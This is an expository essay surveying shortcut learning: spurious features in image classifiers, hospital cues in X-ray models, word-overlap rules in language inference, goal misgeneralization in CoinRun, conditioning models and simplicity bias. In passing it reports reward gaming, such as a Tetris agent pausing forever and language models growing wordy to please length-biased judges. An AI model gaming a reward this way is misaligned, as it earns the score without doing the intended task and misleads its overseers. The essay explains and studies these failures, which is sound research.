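# Shortcut learning and costly signals: features that accompany reward without causing it

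## What it means for a feature to accompany reward without causing it

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a learning system to rely on features that accompanied success during training but did not cause it. Machine learning researchers have studied it under several names. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists dataset bias, simplicity bias and group robustness alongside it. Animals also learn shortcuts. The Gradient's *Shortcuts* recounts an Oxford experiment in which rats found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on the walls. They had appeared to be telling fine shades of colour apart, although rats see colour poorly, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

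The theory of costly signals, developed in economics and biology, deals with a related case. A costly signal indicates a quality without producing it, and it continues to do so because senders who lack the quality would lose more by faking the signal than they could gain.

### Three cases

Sometimes the misleading feature is a cue in the input. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image-recognition service. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. Because a few photographs prove little, they also built a controlled test using pictures from fixed wildlife cameras. A classifier trained on pictures from ten locations misidentified the animal in 19.06% of other pictures from those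 locations and 41.04% of pictures from new locations. Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double, so scenery is probably not the whole explanation.

A feature of a model's output can also be a by-product of training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal habit of ChatGPT, whose use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward designed to encourage this personality tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same task. To that extent, the reward itself encouraged the habit. But mentions of the creatures also increased at nearly the same relative rate in samples without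 the Nerdy instruction, where that reward did not apply. In those samples, the habit was a by-product of training under other conditions.

In the last case, the judge itself uses the feature as a criterion. The judge is whatever assigns the reward, whether a person, a program or another trained model. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) gave automated judges pairs of answers in which one was a wordier rewriting of the other, and the judges favoured the wordier one 60.1% of the time. A system trained against such a judge becomes wordy. In one experiment in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), the average answer of the open model Qwen3-8B grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words or pieces of words). A modified training method raised the model's score on the same benchmark from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers of 1,178 tokens, so the improvement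 did not require longer answers.

### Labels, rewards and judges

When developers train a system on labeled examples, each example comes with the right answer, called its label. The training program measures how far the system's answer is from the label, a quantity called the loss, and adjusts the system's parameters to lower the average loss over all examples. Ye and colleagues point out that this procedure doesn't distinguish attributes of the object from attributes of its surroundings. If grass predicts the label "cow" and is easier to learn than the shape of a cow, relying on grass lowers the loss. Language models begin training in much the same way, with the next word of a text as the label.

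In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards rather than from right answers it can copy. The system is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action or, in a language model, each possible next word. It makes a complete attempt at a task, called a rollout, which the judge then rewards. Training makes rollouts that scored above some baseline more likely and the others less likely. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the baseline. Suppose a model attempts one problem eight times and succeeds four times, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the baseline is the average reward of the eight attempts, each success has an advantage of +0.5 and each failure −0.5. That single number applies to the whole rollout, which may run to thousands of words, and working out which words were responsible for the result is the problem of credit assignment.

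People cannot grade rollouts by the million, so developers often train a model to do it. They collect pairs of answers, record which of the two a person (or another model) preferred, and fit a reward model that gives every answer a score r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and a response that leads by one point has about a 73% chance of being chosen. Reinforcement learning against a judge fitted to human choices is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard version, which trains the policy to maximise the score minus a penalty, λ·D. Here D measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and λ sets the weight of the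 penalty. The penalty keeps the policy near its starting point but does not correct a score that is based on the wrong feature.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program can replace the reward model for tasks with checkable answers, such as a sum or code that must pass tests. The program checks only the final answer and ignores the wording that led to it, so it cannot give extra reward for goblins or length. But the reward still applies to the whole rollout. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) explains that when a rollout succeeds, every action in it becomes slightly more likely, including any stumble or repetition that happened to follow the good reasoning.

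### Seeing a feature and setting it

An invented example shows how a feature can predict success and contribute nothing to it. A policy reasons carefully in half of its rollouts. Careful rollouts succeed 80% of the time and careless ones 20%. The policy also has a verbal tic, some stray phrase, which turns up in 60% of careful rollouts and 20% of careless ones. Out of 1,000 rollouts, the counts are these:

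| Rollouts | Number | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with the tic | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| Careful, without it | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Careless, with the tic | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Careless, without it | 400 | 80 | 20% |

Someone who sees only the tic and the result will count 260 successes in the 400 rollouts with the tic (65%) and 240 in the 600 without it (40%). The tic appears to raise the success rate by 25 percentage points. We write these rates as P(success | tic) = 0.65 and P(success | no tic) = 0.40, where the bar means "among cases where we observe".

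Suppose that an experimenter adds the tic to every rollout and changes nothing else. Half of the rollouts are still careful, so the success rate is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%. If the experimenter instead deletes the tic everywhere, the success rate is again 50%. This is written P(success | do(tic)) = P(success | do(no tic)) = 0.50. The word "do", which the computer scientist Judea Pearl brought into statistics, shows that a feature was set by hand rather than observed. The tic is informative in unedited rollouts because 75% of those with it are careful, compared with a third of those without it, but adding or deleting it doesn't change which rollouts are careful.

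If every rollout were careful, 80% would succeed, compared with 20% if every rollout were careless. Care is therefore a causal feature, meaning that changing it alone changes the intended outcome. The tic, by contrast, is a proxy feature, because it is statistically associated with the reward but does not bring about the outcome the reward is meant to mark. A shortcut is a decision rule built on a proxy feature, which works in training and fails when the association breaks.

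The definition refers to the intended outcome because reward can differ from it. In the example they coincide, since the judge rewards only success. But if a judge favours long answers, padding an answer raises its expected score, so P(reward | do(longer)) is higher than P(reward | do(shorter)), and length is a cause of reward. Length is still a proxy, because padding does not make the answer better. Similarly, in the cow example, placing grass behind a horse may change a classifier's answer, but the animal is still a horse.

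Confusing the two probabilities also leads to mistakes about real judges. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) added typing errors only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then scored the reviews with a reward model that penalises typing errors and should ignore the first letter. A plain comparison of average scores made an opening vowel look harmful, and more so as more errors were added. The effect was close to zero when Reber and colleagues corrected the errors and compared versions of the same review that differed in the opening letter. Two texts that differ only in the feature under test form a counterfactual pair, and comparing them is the closest one can come to "do" with text. Using this method, *RATE* found that some of the length bias reported in reward models may be an artefact of plain comparison.

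The calculation for the tic assumes that adding or removing it changes nothing else. This is a strong assumption for a language model, because each word it produces depends on all the words before it, so an inserted or deleted phrase can change the reasoning that follows.

Some definitions are narrower. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) splits a system's input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part must add information about the target that the core part lacks, but only during training and not in use. By that standard, the tic would not count as spurious for an observer who can see whether a rollout is careful, because careful rollouts succeed 80% of the time with or without the tic. The tic is informative only to an observer who cannot see the care, or sees it badly. Many judges are in that position because they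 see the text and must guess at the quality of the thinking.

### Which rules a test can tell apart

If proxies predict success so well in training, an ordinary examination of the finished system may not expose them. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, set out why with a toy problem. A network had to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures the stars always stood at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The possible rules sort themselves by how far they carry:

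| Kind of rule | Fits the training set | Passes a test from the same source | Survives changed conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | No | No | No | Answer "star" at any white pixel |
| Overfitting | Yes | No | No | Memorise the training pictures |
| Shortcut | Yes | Yes | No | Go by position, or count white pixels |
| Intended | Yes | Yes | Yes | Go by shape |

Testing a network on new pictures drawn in the same way as the training pictures can show whether it has memorised the training set. It cannot show whether the network has learned a shortcut, because the stars are in the same corners as before. The network in the experiment had learned position, so it did very well on such a test but dropped to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes.

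Calling shape the intended rule is a human judgment. Nothing in the training pictures favours shape, and a network that uses position has solved the problem it was given. The last "yes" in the table depends on which conditions the testers think to change. If they randomise only the size of the shapes, a network that counts white pixels would fail, but one that uses position would pass.

The cleanest way to change the conditions is to keep the correct answer the same. Tanaka and colleagues trained a model to predict which of two search algorithms would do better on a mathematical problem. Both algorithms use only the ranking of the values they find, so stretching the values without changing their order doesn't affect either one's performance. The model reached an R² of 0.85 on the original test problems, where 1 is perfect prediction, but only 0.23 on the stretched ones. A second model, restricted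 to features that stretching cannot affect, scored 0.45 on both. So part of the first model's 0.85 came from information that had no bearing on which algorithm did better, and it outscored the second model on problems from the same source as its training data despite being the worse model.

Geirhos and colleagues extend the idea of a shortcut to reinforcement learning. Their example is a program that learned to pause Tetris and so never lost. Pausing did earn the reward, as padding does with a judge that scores longer answers higher, but the program wasn't playing the game.

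### Five explanations

Why learning systems take up such features, and what keeps the features in place, has five main explanations:

- Shortcuts come from the training data, in which proxy and cause occur together so regularly that the examples cannot tell them apart.
- Learners favour features that are easy to learn, and settle on an easy proxy even where a harder causal feature would predict as well.
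- Reward strengthens whatever was present at success, including spandrels, the biologists' word for by-products that have no use of their own.
- The judge itself rewards the wrong feature, and the system learns exactly what the judge pays for.
- A feature stays a reliable sign of quality only while faking it costs more than it gains, and it loses its meaning once anyone can produce it cheaply.

These explanations can all be true of a single habit. OpenAI attributes its models' frequent mentions of goblins first to a reward that favoured them, and then to later rounds of training on model-written text in which goblins were already common.

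## The view that shortcuts come from the training data

Suppose that every training picture of a cow contains grass and no other training picture does. A rule based on grass and a rule based on the animal then give the same answer for every training picture, so they have the same loss under any loss function. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. On this view, the learner works correctly and the shortcut comes from the training examples.

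Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows how little such examples can settle. Let A be the rule based on the animal and B the rule based on grass. Each example, with picture x and label y, changes the odds between them by a ratio:

new odds of A against B = old odds × P(y | x, A) / P(y | x, B)

When both rules give the correct label the same probability, the ratio is 1, and the odds stay the same however many such pictures there are. But if a picture shows a cow on a beach, and A gives the label "cow" a probability of 0.99 while B gives it 0.01, that one picture multiplies the odds in favor of A by 99. Neural networks do not calculate these odds, so the formula measures the evidence in the data, not what a network learns from it.

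### How a cue comes to predict the label

Confounding occurs when a third factor influences both the cue and the label. In the earlier example of the verbal tic, careful reasoning was the confounder. Suppose a hidden factor C influences both X and Y, while X, like the tic, has no effect on Y. Chang and Geng (2026) prove in *Epistemic Regret Minimization* that, in reinforcement learning, a reward that depends only on X and Y fits the false account, in which X causes Y, just as well as the true one, and that more rewards of the same kind cannot rule out the false account. An agent can avoid this problem if it can set X itself, independently of C, and record what happens to Y.

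Selection effects come from the way people gather the examples. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* suggests that a hospital might keep one X-ray machine in its COVID-19 ward, and that if the machine leaves a recognisable signature on its images, the signature would predict the diagnosis. Ye and colleagues add two related sources of misleading cues. The first is a dataset dominated by one group, where a cue that works for that group gives a low average loss even if it fails for everyone else. The second is a small sample, which contains chance patterns. A larger sample from the same source will average out the chance patterns but reproduce the confounding and the selection effects.

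A dataset is underspecified when many different rules fit it equally well, a problem that D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) discuss in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The stars and moons in fixed corners and the cows on grass are both examples. Confounding and selection produce underspecification when they make the cue match the label in every example. If some examples break the match, one rule fits the data better, though perhaps only slightly.

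### Chest X-rays and the hospitals they came from

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The share of images labeled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at a hospital network in Indiana. They scored each neural network by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, where guessing gives 0.5.

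A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together scored 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. It also scored lower within each hospital, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. The combined score could exceed both because a pair of images from the pooled set often comes from different hospitals, and the one with pneumonia is then usually from Mount Sinai. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave 0.861.

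The networks could have recognised which hospital an image came from. A separate network trained to identify the source was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left and right. Removing the token would not have solved the problem, because many other parts of the image also revealed the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

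To test whether the association between hospital and pneumonia itself caused the problem, the researchers built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients per hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from both hospitals | AUC on images from Indiana |
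|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The same kind of network benefited from the hospital cue when the cue was informative, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. This is good evidence for the data view, because the researchers changed the association between hospital and pneumonia but kept the learner the same. The fall in the last column is less certain than the rise in the column before it, because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the margins of error for its five scores overlap.

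Testing at a new hospital will not expose every shortcut of this kind. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so tubes are common in X-rays with that diagnosis. As Zech and colleagues point out, a network might learn to detect the tube. It could then do well at many hospitals and still miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

### Word overlap in pairs of sentences

The hospital cue was a mark on the image unrelated to lungs, but in language a cue can be much closer to the task. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied natural language inference, in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that models were using a simple rule, answering that the second sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the first. The rule works for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge",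 but it wrongly gives the same answer when the second sentence is "The judge paid the actor".

In MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 sentence pairs, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that supported the rule and 261 that contradicted it, so the rule was right 89% of the time when it applied. In 133 of the exceptions, the first sentence contained a negation that the second lacked. These were weak evidence against the rule, because a model could get them right by learning a second shortcut about the word "not".

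The researchers then wrote a test called HANS, with 30,000 pairs covering word overlap and two narrower versions of the rule. The rules gave the right answer for half of the pairs. The researchers trained four models of different designs on MNLI, and all four did well on its ordinary test. On HANS, the models were nearly always right when the rules worked, but in most cases they scored below 10% on the other pairs, where guessing would give 50%. BERT, a leading language model at the time, scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". People recruited online also found HANS harder than MNLI, but their accuracy was 75% where the second sentence followed from the first and 77% where it did not, so they were probably not using the same rules.

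Adding 30,000 HANS-type pairs to the training set, about 8% of its original size, largely fixed the models, except one that ignores word order and so could not solve some of the cases. BERT's score on the ordinary MNLI test rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%, so that test had barely reflected the fault or its repair.

The new data could also introduce a new shortcut. In one trial, McCoy and colleagues included examples where the second sentence did not follow from a passive first sentence, but left out examples where it did. BERT then scored 0% on the kind they left out, probably because it had learned that a passive first sentence means "does not follow".

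### Pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues argue that image datasets also contain predictive patterns that people cannot see, unlike a metal token or repeated words. They began with adversarial examples, which are pictures that a classifier gets wrong after changes too small for people to notice. Many researchers had treated these errors as flaws in the classifier.

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, which means the feature tends to match the label. It is robustly useful if the average of y·f(x + δ) stays above zero even when an adversary chooses the worst small change δ for each picture. Ordinary training lowers the loss by using any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

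To test whether the fragile features carry real information, the researchers took pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each picture imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to another class, then labeled it as that class. To a person, every picture in the new training set looked mislabeled. For example, a picture of a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

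The new classifier was right 63.3% of the time when the new labels were chosen at random, compared with 95.3% for one trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. A stricter version gave every class one fixed wrong label, so all the dogs, for example, were labeled "cat". A classifier that had learned what dogs look like would call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The new classifier scored 43.7%, so much of what it learned must have come from patterns that people could not see.

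The researchers also built a training set that kept mainly the features used by a classifier already trained to resist adversarial changes. A new classifier trained on these pictures showed considerable resistance too, even though its training procedure included nothing to encourage it. They concluded that vulnerability is partly a property of the dataset.

These invisible patterns are proxies, since altering them does not change whether the picture shows a dog. Unlike the hospital cue, they still predict the label in ordinary new photographs and fail only when someone tampers with the picture. The training data do not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed some that do not use such patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as a separate kind.

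### The coin at the end of the level

Rewards can be as ambiguous as labels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on a great many of them, but the coin is always at the far right.

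Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward was exactly what the designers intended, but in training the agents could earn as much of it by going right as by seeking the coin.

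An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, so the trained agent should be compared with one that cannot see the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels and the comparison agent in 55.50%. Even that small difference may only mean the trained agent was better at staying alive.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it, and they improved further as that share increased. Going by the replication's figure, an agent that ignored the coin would miss it in at most 45% of those levels, or less than 1% of all levels. A small loss of reward was therefore enough to change what the agent learned. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level could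 find coins anywhere.

### Why more of the same data does not help

If shortcuts come from the data, a proxy persists because it fits each new example from the same source. The rule based on the proxy gives the right answer, so the loss is low and training changes the rule very little. An agent in reinforcement learning produces its own experience, but this helps only if its actions can separate the proxy from the cause. The CoinRun agent could move freely and still never find a coin anywhere but the far end of the level.

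Tanaka and colleagues tested this directly in their study of algorithm selection, where stretching the values of the test problems had exposed their model's shortcut. Stretching did not affect 36 of the model's 59 input features, so the model had sound information available, but it also relied on the other features. Two learners of another type, built from decision trees, showed the same weakness.

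Doubling the training set with more ordinary problems left the model's R² on stretched problems at 0.27 or less. Adding stretched copies of the training problems instead raised it to 0.58 but reduced accuracy on the original problems. Extra ordinary problems did help when the researchers removed the shortcut by giving the model only features based on rankings, which stretching cannot affect. Its R² then rose from 0.66 to 0.74. The direct evidence is limited to one pair of algorithms on one benchmark, and the comparison that revealed the shortcut became inconclusive when Tanaka and colleagues also accounted for the choice of mathematical functions in the benchmark.

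Collecting data from similar places may not remove the problem either. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. The researchers expected fewer misleading cues in a second dataset drawn from a single region, but models trained on it also did well on its own images and badly on images from elsewhere.

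### The objection that learners choose differently

The main objection is that different learners rely on different cues in the same data, so the data cannot be the whole explanation. Geirhos and colleagues note that the network that sorted stars from moons by position was fully connected. A convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors across the whole picture, could not have taken that shortcut. In McCoy and colleagues' experiment, a model that was given the grammatical structure of each sentence did markedly better on some types of sentence pair than two other models trained on the same examples.

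Even parts of a single agent can learn different shortcuts from the same levels and rewards. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable. The agent reached the wall in 114 trials and went straight through every time, although the critic gave the highest value to positions just in front of it. The actor had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to value the wall.

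Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had given it no reason to prefer colour to shape, so the preference must have come from the learner. They conclude that the outcome depends mostly on inductive biases, the assumptions built into a model and its training method.

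Defenders of the data view can reply that the learner could settle on the wrong rule only because the data fit more than one. In the formula for the odds, inductive bias corresponds to the old odds, which determine the outcome only when the examples don't. A convolutional network may ignore position, but it could still separate stars from moons by counting white pixels. McCoy and colleagues make a similar case about BERT. Other tests had shown that it could tell subjects from objects, so it probably had the information it needed when it scored 0% on the swapped sentences. Training it on more examples fixed the problem without any change to its design.

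The reply is convincing when proxy and cause agree in every example, but weaker when the data already contain exceptions. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the goal, a piece of cheese, at random within a region around the top right corner. The agent kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large, even though the training rewards already favoured following the cheese. Models trained on MNLI also learned the word-overlap rule, despite 261 pairs that contradict it. Exceptions may be too rare to affect the average loss much, but how many a learner needs depends partly on how much easier the proxy is to learn than the cause.

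## The view that learners favour features that are easy to learn

When two cues predict an outcome equally well, a learner may still rely on one far more than the other. Psychologists studied this in animals long before anyone trained neural networks on images. In classical conditioning, an animal learns that a cue, such as a light or a tone, predicts an outcome, such as food or a shock.

### Overshadowing and blocking

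Pairing a cue with an outcome is not enough to make an animal connect the two. Technology Networks describes an experiment in which the psychologist Robert Rescorla gave two groups of animals the same number of tones paired with shocks. One group received shocks only with the tone, while the other was just as likely to receive a shock without it. Only the first group learned to associate the tone with the shock.

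In 1972, Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule that explains the difference. After each trial, the associative strength V of every cue that was present changes by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here α is the salience of the cue (roughly, how noticeable it is), β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome, and λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support. ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present, so the bracket is the prediction error, the part of the outcome the animal did not expect. Navarro explains in *RW1972* that this error is global, meaning all the cues present share it. In Rescorla's second group, the cage was also a cue. Because it was present for every shock, it came to predict the shocks and left little error to drive learning about the tone.

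Suppose that a loud tone with a salience of 0.4 and a dim light with a salience of 0.1 always appear together before food. If β and λ are both 1 and neither cue has any strength at first, the rule gives these values:

| Trial | Prediction error | Tone after the trial | Light after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.175 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
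| After many trials | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Psychologists call this overshadowing. The light is a good predictor, and if it had appeared alone it would have passed 0.9 on the 22nd trial and continued towards 1. With the tone present it stops at 0.2, because learning about the tone removes most of the prediction error before the learner has learned much about the light.

A cue can also gain little or no strength because it is introduced late. Suppose the experimenter presents the light alone until its strength reaches 1, then adds the tone. The prediction error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so the tone gains no strength, even though it is four times as salient as the light. Leon Kamin discovered this effect, called blocking, in the late 1960s. If the light had reached only 0.9, the two cues would have shared the remaining 0.1 in proportion to their salience, with 0.08 going to the tone and 0.02 to the light.

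### The rule as gradient descent

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each parameter in proportion to how steeply the loss falls when that parameter moves. The Rescorla–Wagner rule is a simple case of it. In Braun's lecture *Rescorla-Wagner rule* (2020), the expected reward is a linear prediction, v = w·u. Each entry of u is 1 if a cue is present and 0 if it is absent, and w holds the weights. If the actual reward is r and the loss is ½(r − v)², the slope of the loss with respect to the weight wᵢ is −(r − v)uᵢ. A step of size ε down the slope is therefore

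Δwᵢ = ε(r − v)uᵢ

This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with ε in place of αβ. Inputs of different sizes can give cues different saliences. An input of size a contributes a·w to the prediction, and one step changes that contribution by ε·a² times the error, so doubling a cue's input quadruples its salience.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that shortcut learning may be common to biological and artificial learning systems. The shared arithmetic is one reason to expect this, but a network with several layers is not a linear predictor, and experiments are needed to find out whether it behaves like one.

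### Simplicity bias

In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen trained image classifiers on images that each had a shape, a texture and a colour. In each training set, two of these features always matched the label, so they were equally informative. When those two were colour and shape, the trained networks represented colour much more clearly than shape. When they were shape and texture, the networks represented shape more clearly than texture. Even before training, a linear classifier could read colour from the network most accurately and texture least accurately.

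Simplicity bias is the tendency of ordinary training to find simple solutions. Many researchers had considered it a benefit, because it could explain why large networks do well on new examples instead of memorising old ones. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined it precisely and found that it could also do harm. They measured a feature's complexity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. A linear feature needs one piece, while a "5-slab" feature, in which the two classes alternate in five stripes, needs four.

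Shah and colleagues tested which features a network used by shuffling a feature's values among the examples, which removed its relationship to the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the 5-slab features had no effect on their answers, even though each of those features predicted the label perfectly. One type of network relied on a single simple feature and ignored 249 complex ones. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

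The result was the same with pictures. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 above every photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 above every photograph of a truck. Four standard image classifiers relied only on the digit. One of them could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when given only the photographs.

In these experiments the simple feature was always right, so relying on it did not hurt the networks in training. Shah and colleagues then made the simple feature right for at most 95% of examples, while the 7-slab features were still always right. The networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples, and their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the simple feature. An extensive search over training settings did not help. Here the preference for simplicity made the networks worse even at the task they were trained on.

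This evidence comes from artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers relied on such datasets because nobody had a general definition of a feature, and features are easier to specify in data one has built. Simplicity can also matter when there is no obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a model can perform worse on one group than another, even when the data is balanced, solely because that group's examples are more complex for the model.

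### Gradient starvation

The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed it into a theory of why networks miss useful features. The theory concerns cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. With two classes, the loss for one example is log(1 + e^−m), where m is the network's score in favour of the right answer. The example affects training in proportion to the slope of this loss, which has the size

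1 / (1 + e^m)

The factor is 0.5 at the start, when m is about 0. It falls to 0.12 when m reaches 2 and to 0.018 when m reaches 4, at which point the example has less than 4% of its original influence.

Suppose a linear classifier has two features that always agree with the label, one with an input of size 2 and the other with an input of size 1. On the first training step, the larger feature's contribution to the score grows four times as fast. As the score rises, the gradient shrinks for the whole example, so both contributions grow more slowly. When the score reaches 4, the larger feature contributes 3.2 and the smaller one 0.8, and the gradient is too small to change them much. The classifier is 98% confident when both features are present but only 69% confident when only the smaller one is. If the larger input had been of size 4, the smaller feature would have contributed only 0.24 to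 the same score.

Pezeshki and colleagues define one feature as starving another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens whenever one feature is stronger and the two are coupled, meaning that learning one affects the learning of the other. The proof assumes two classes, two features, a weak coupling and an extremely wide network, whose output behaves almost like a linear function of its parameters.

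They illustrated the effect with two crescents of points, one for each class. In one version, no straight line could separate the crescents, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. When they shifted the points slightly to leave a narrow gap between the crescents, the network separated the classes by horizontal position alone, with a boundary very close to the points. Longer training, a different architecture and several standard ways to prevent overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

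If confidence stops the network from learning the second feature, keeping the network less confident should help. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large output scores, and the network learned the curved boundary despite the gap. This result supports the theory better than the original failure does, because they changed the supposed cause and the effect disappeared.

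On this view, a shortcut persists because once the easy feature fits the training data, little error is left to teach the network anything else. In the explanation based on data, a proxy survives because no example contradicts it. Here, the examples may contain a better feature, and even some exceptions to the proxy, but the network learns from them too slowly for it to matter. Starvation can also be useful, because ignoring the weaker features prevents some overfitting if the dominant one works as well in use as in training.

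### Predictivity and availability

A network might use a feature because it is more reliable or because it is easier to extract, and ordinary datasets mix the two. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated these two causes. A feature's predictivity is the probability that it indicates the right label, and its availability is whatever makes a model use it more than its predictivity would justify. The researchers varied availability by making a feature's input larger and by passing the feature through extra layers of calculation that the model would have to undo.

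In Hermann and colleagues' main experiments, a less available "core" feature was right 90% of the time, and a more available shortcut was right no more often than that. Because the two were only partly correlated, the best possible classifier could make some use of both. The researchers calculated how much that classifier would rely on the shortcut and counted only reliance beyond that level as bias. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time but its input was 64 times as large as the core feature's, the networks relied on it too much, and deeper networks did so more. Linear models showed little bias, but it appeared in networks with even one hidden layer of nonlinear units.

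The finding about linear models seems to contradict the overshadowing example, where a linear predictor gave the tone four times the strength of the light, but the data in the two cases differ. The tone and the light always appear together, so any two strengths that add up to 1 predict the food perfectly. A strength of 0.8 for the tone and 0.2 for the light fits the animal's experience as well as the reverse, so salience determines which strength each one gets.

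In the data that Hermann and colleagues used, the features sometimes disagree, and only one weighting is best. The tone and the light can also be made to disagree. Suppose they start with the strengths they ended with before, 0.8 and 0.2, and trials alternate between the tone alone without food and both cues with food. The only strengths that predict every trial correctly are now 0 for the tone and 1 for the light. After ten rounds the rule gives 0.31 and 0.55, and after fifty it gives 0.03 and 0.96. Salience still affects how quickly the strengths approach their final values, but it no longer affects what those values are. A linear model could therefore still favour the larger input if its training stops early.

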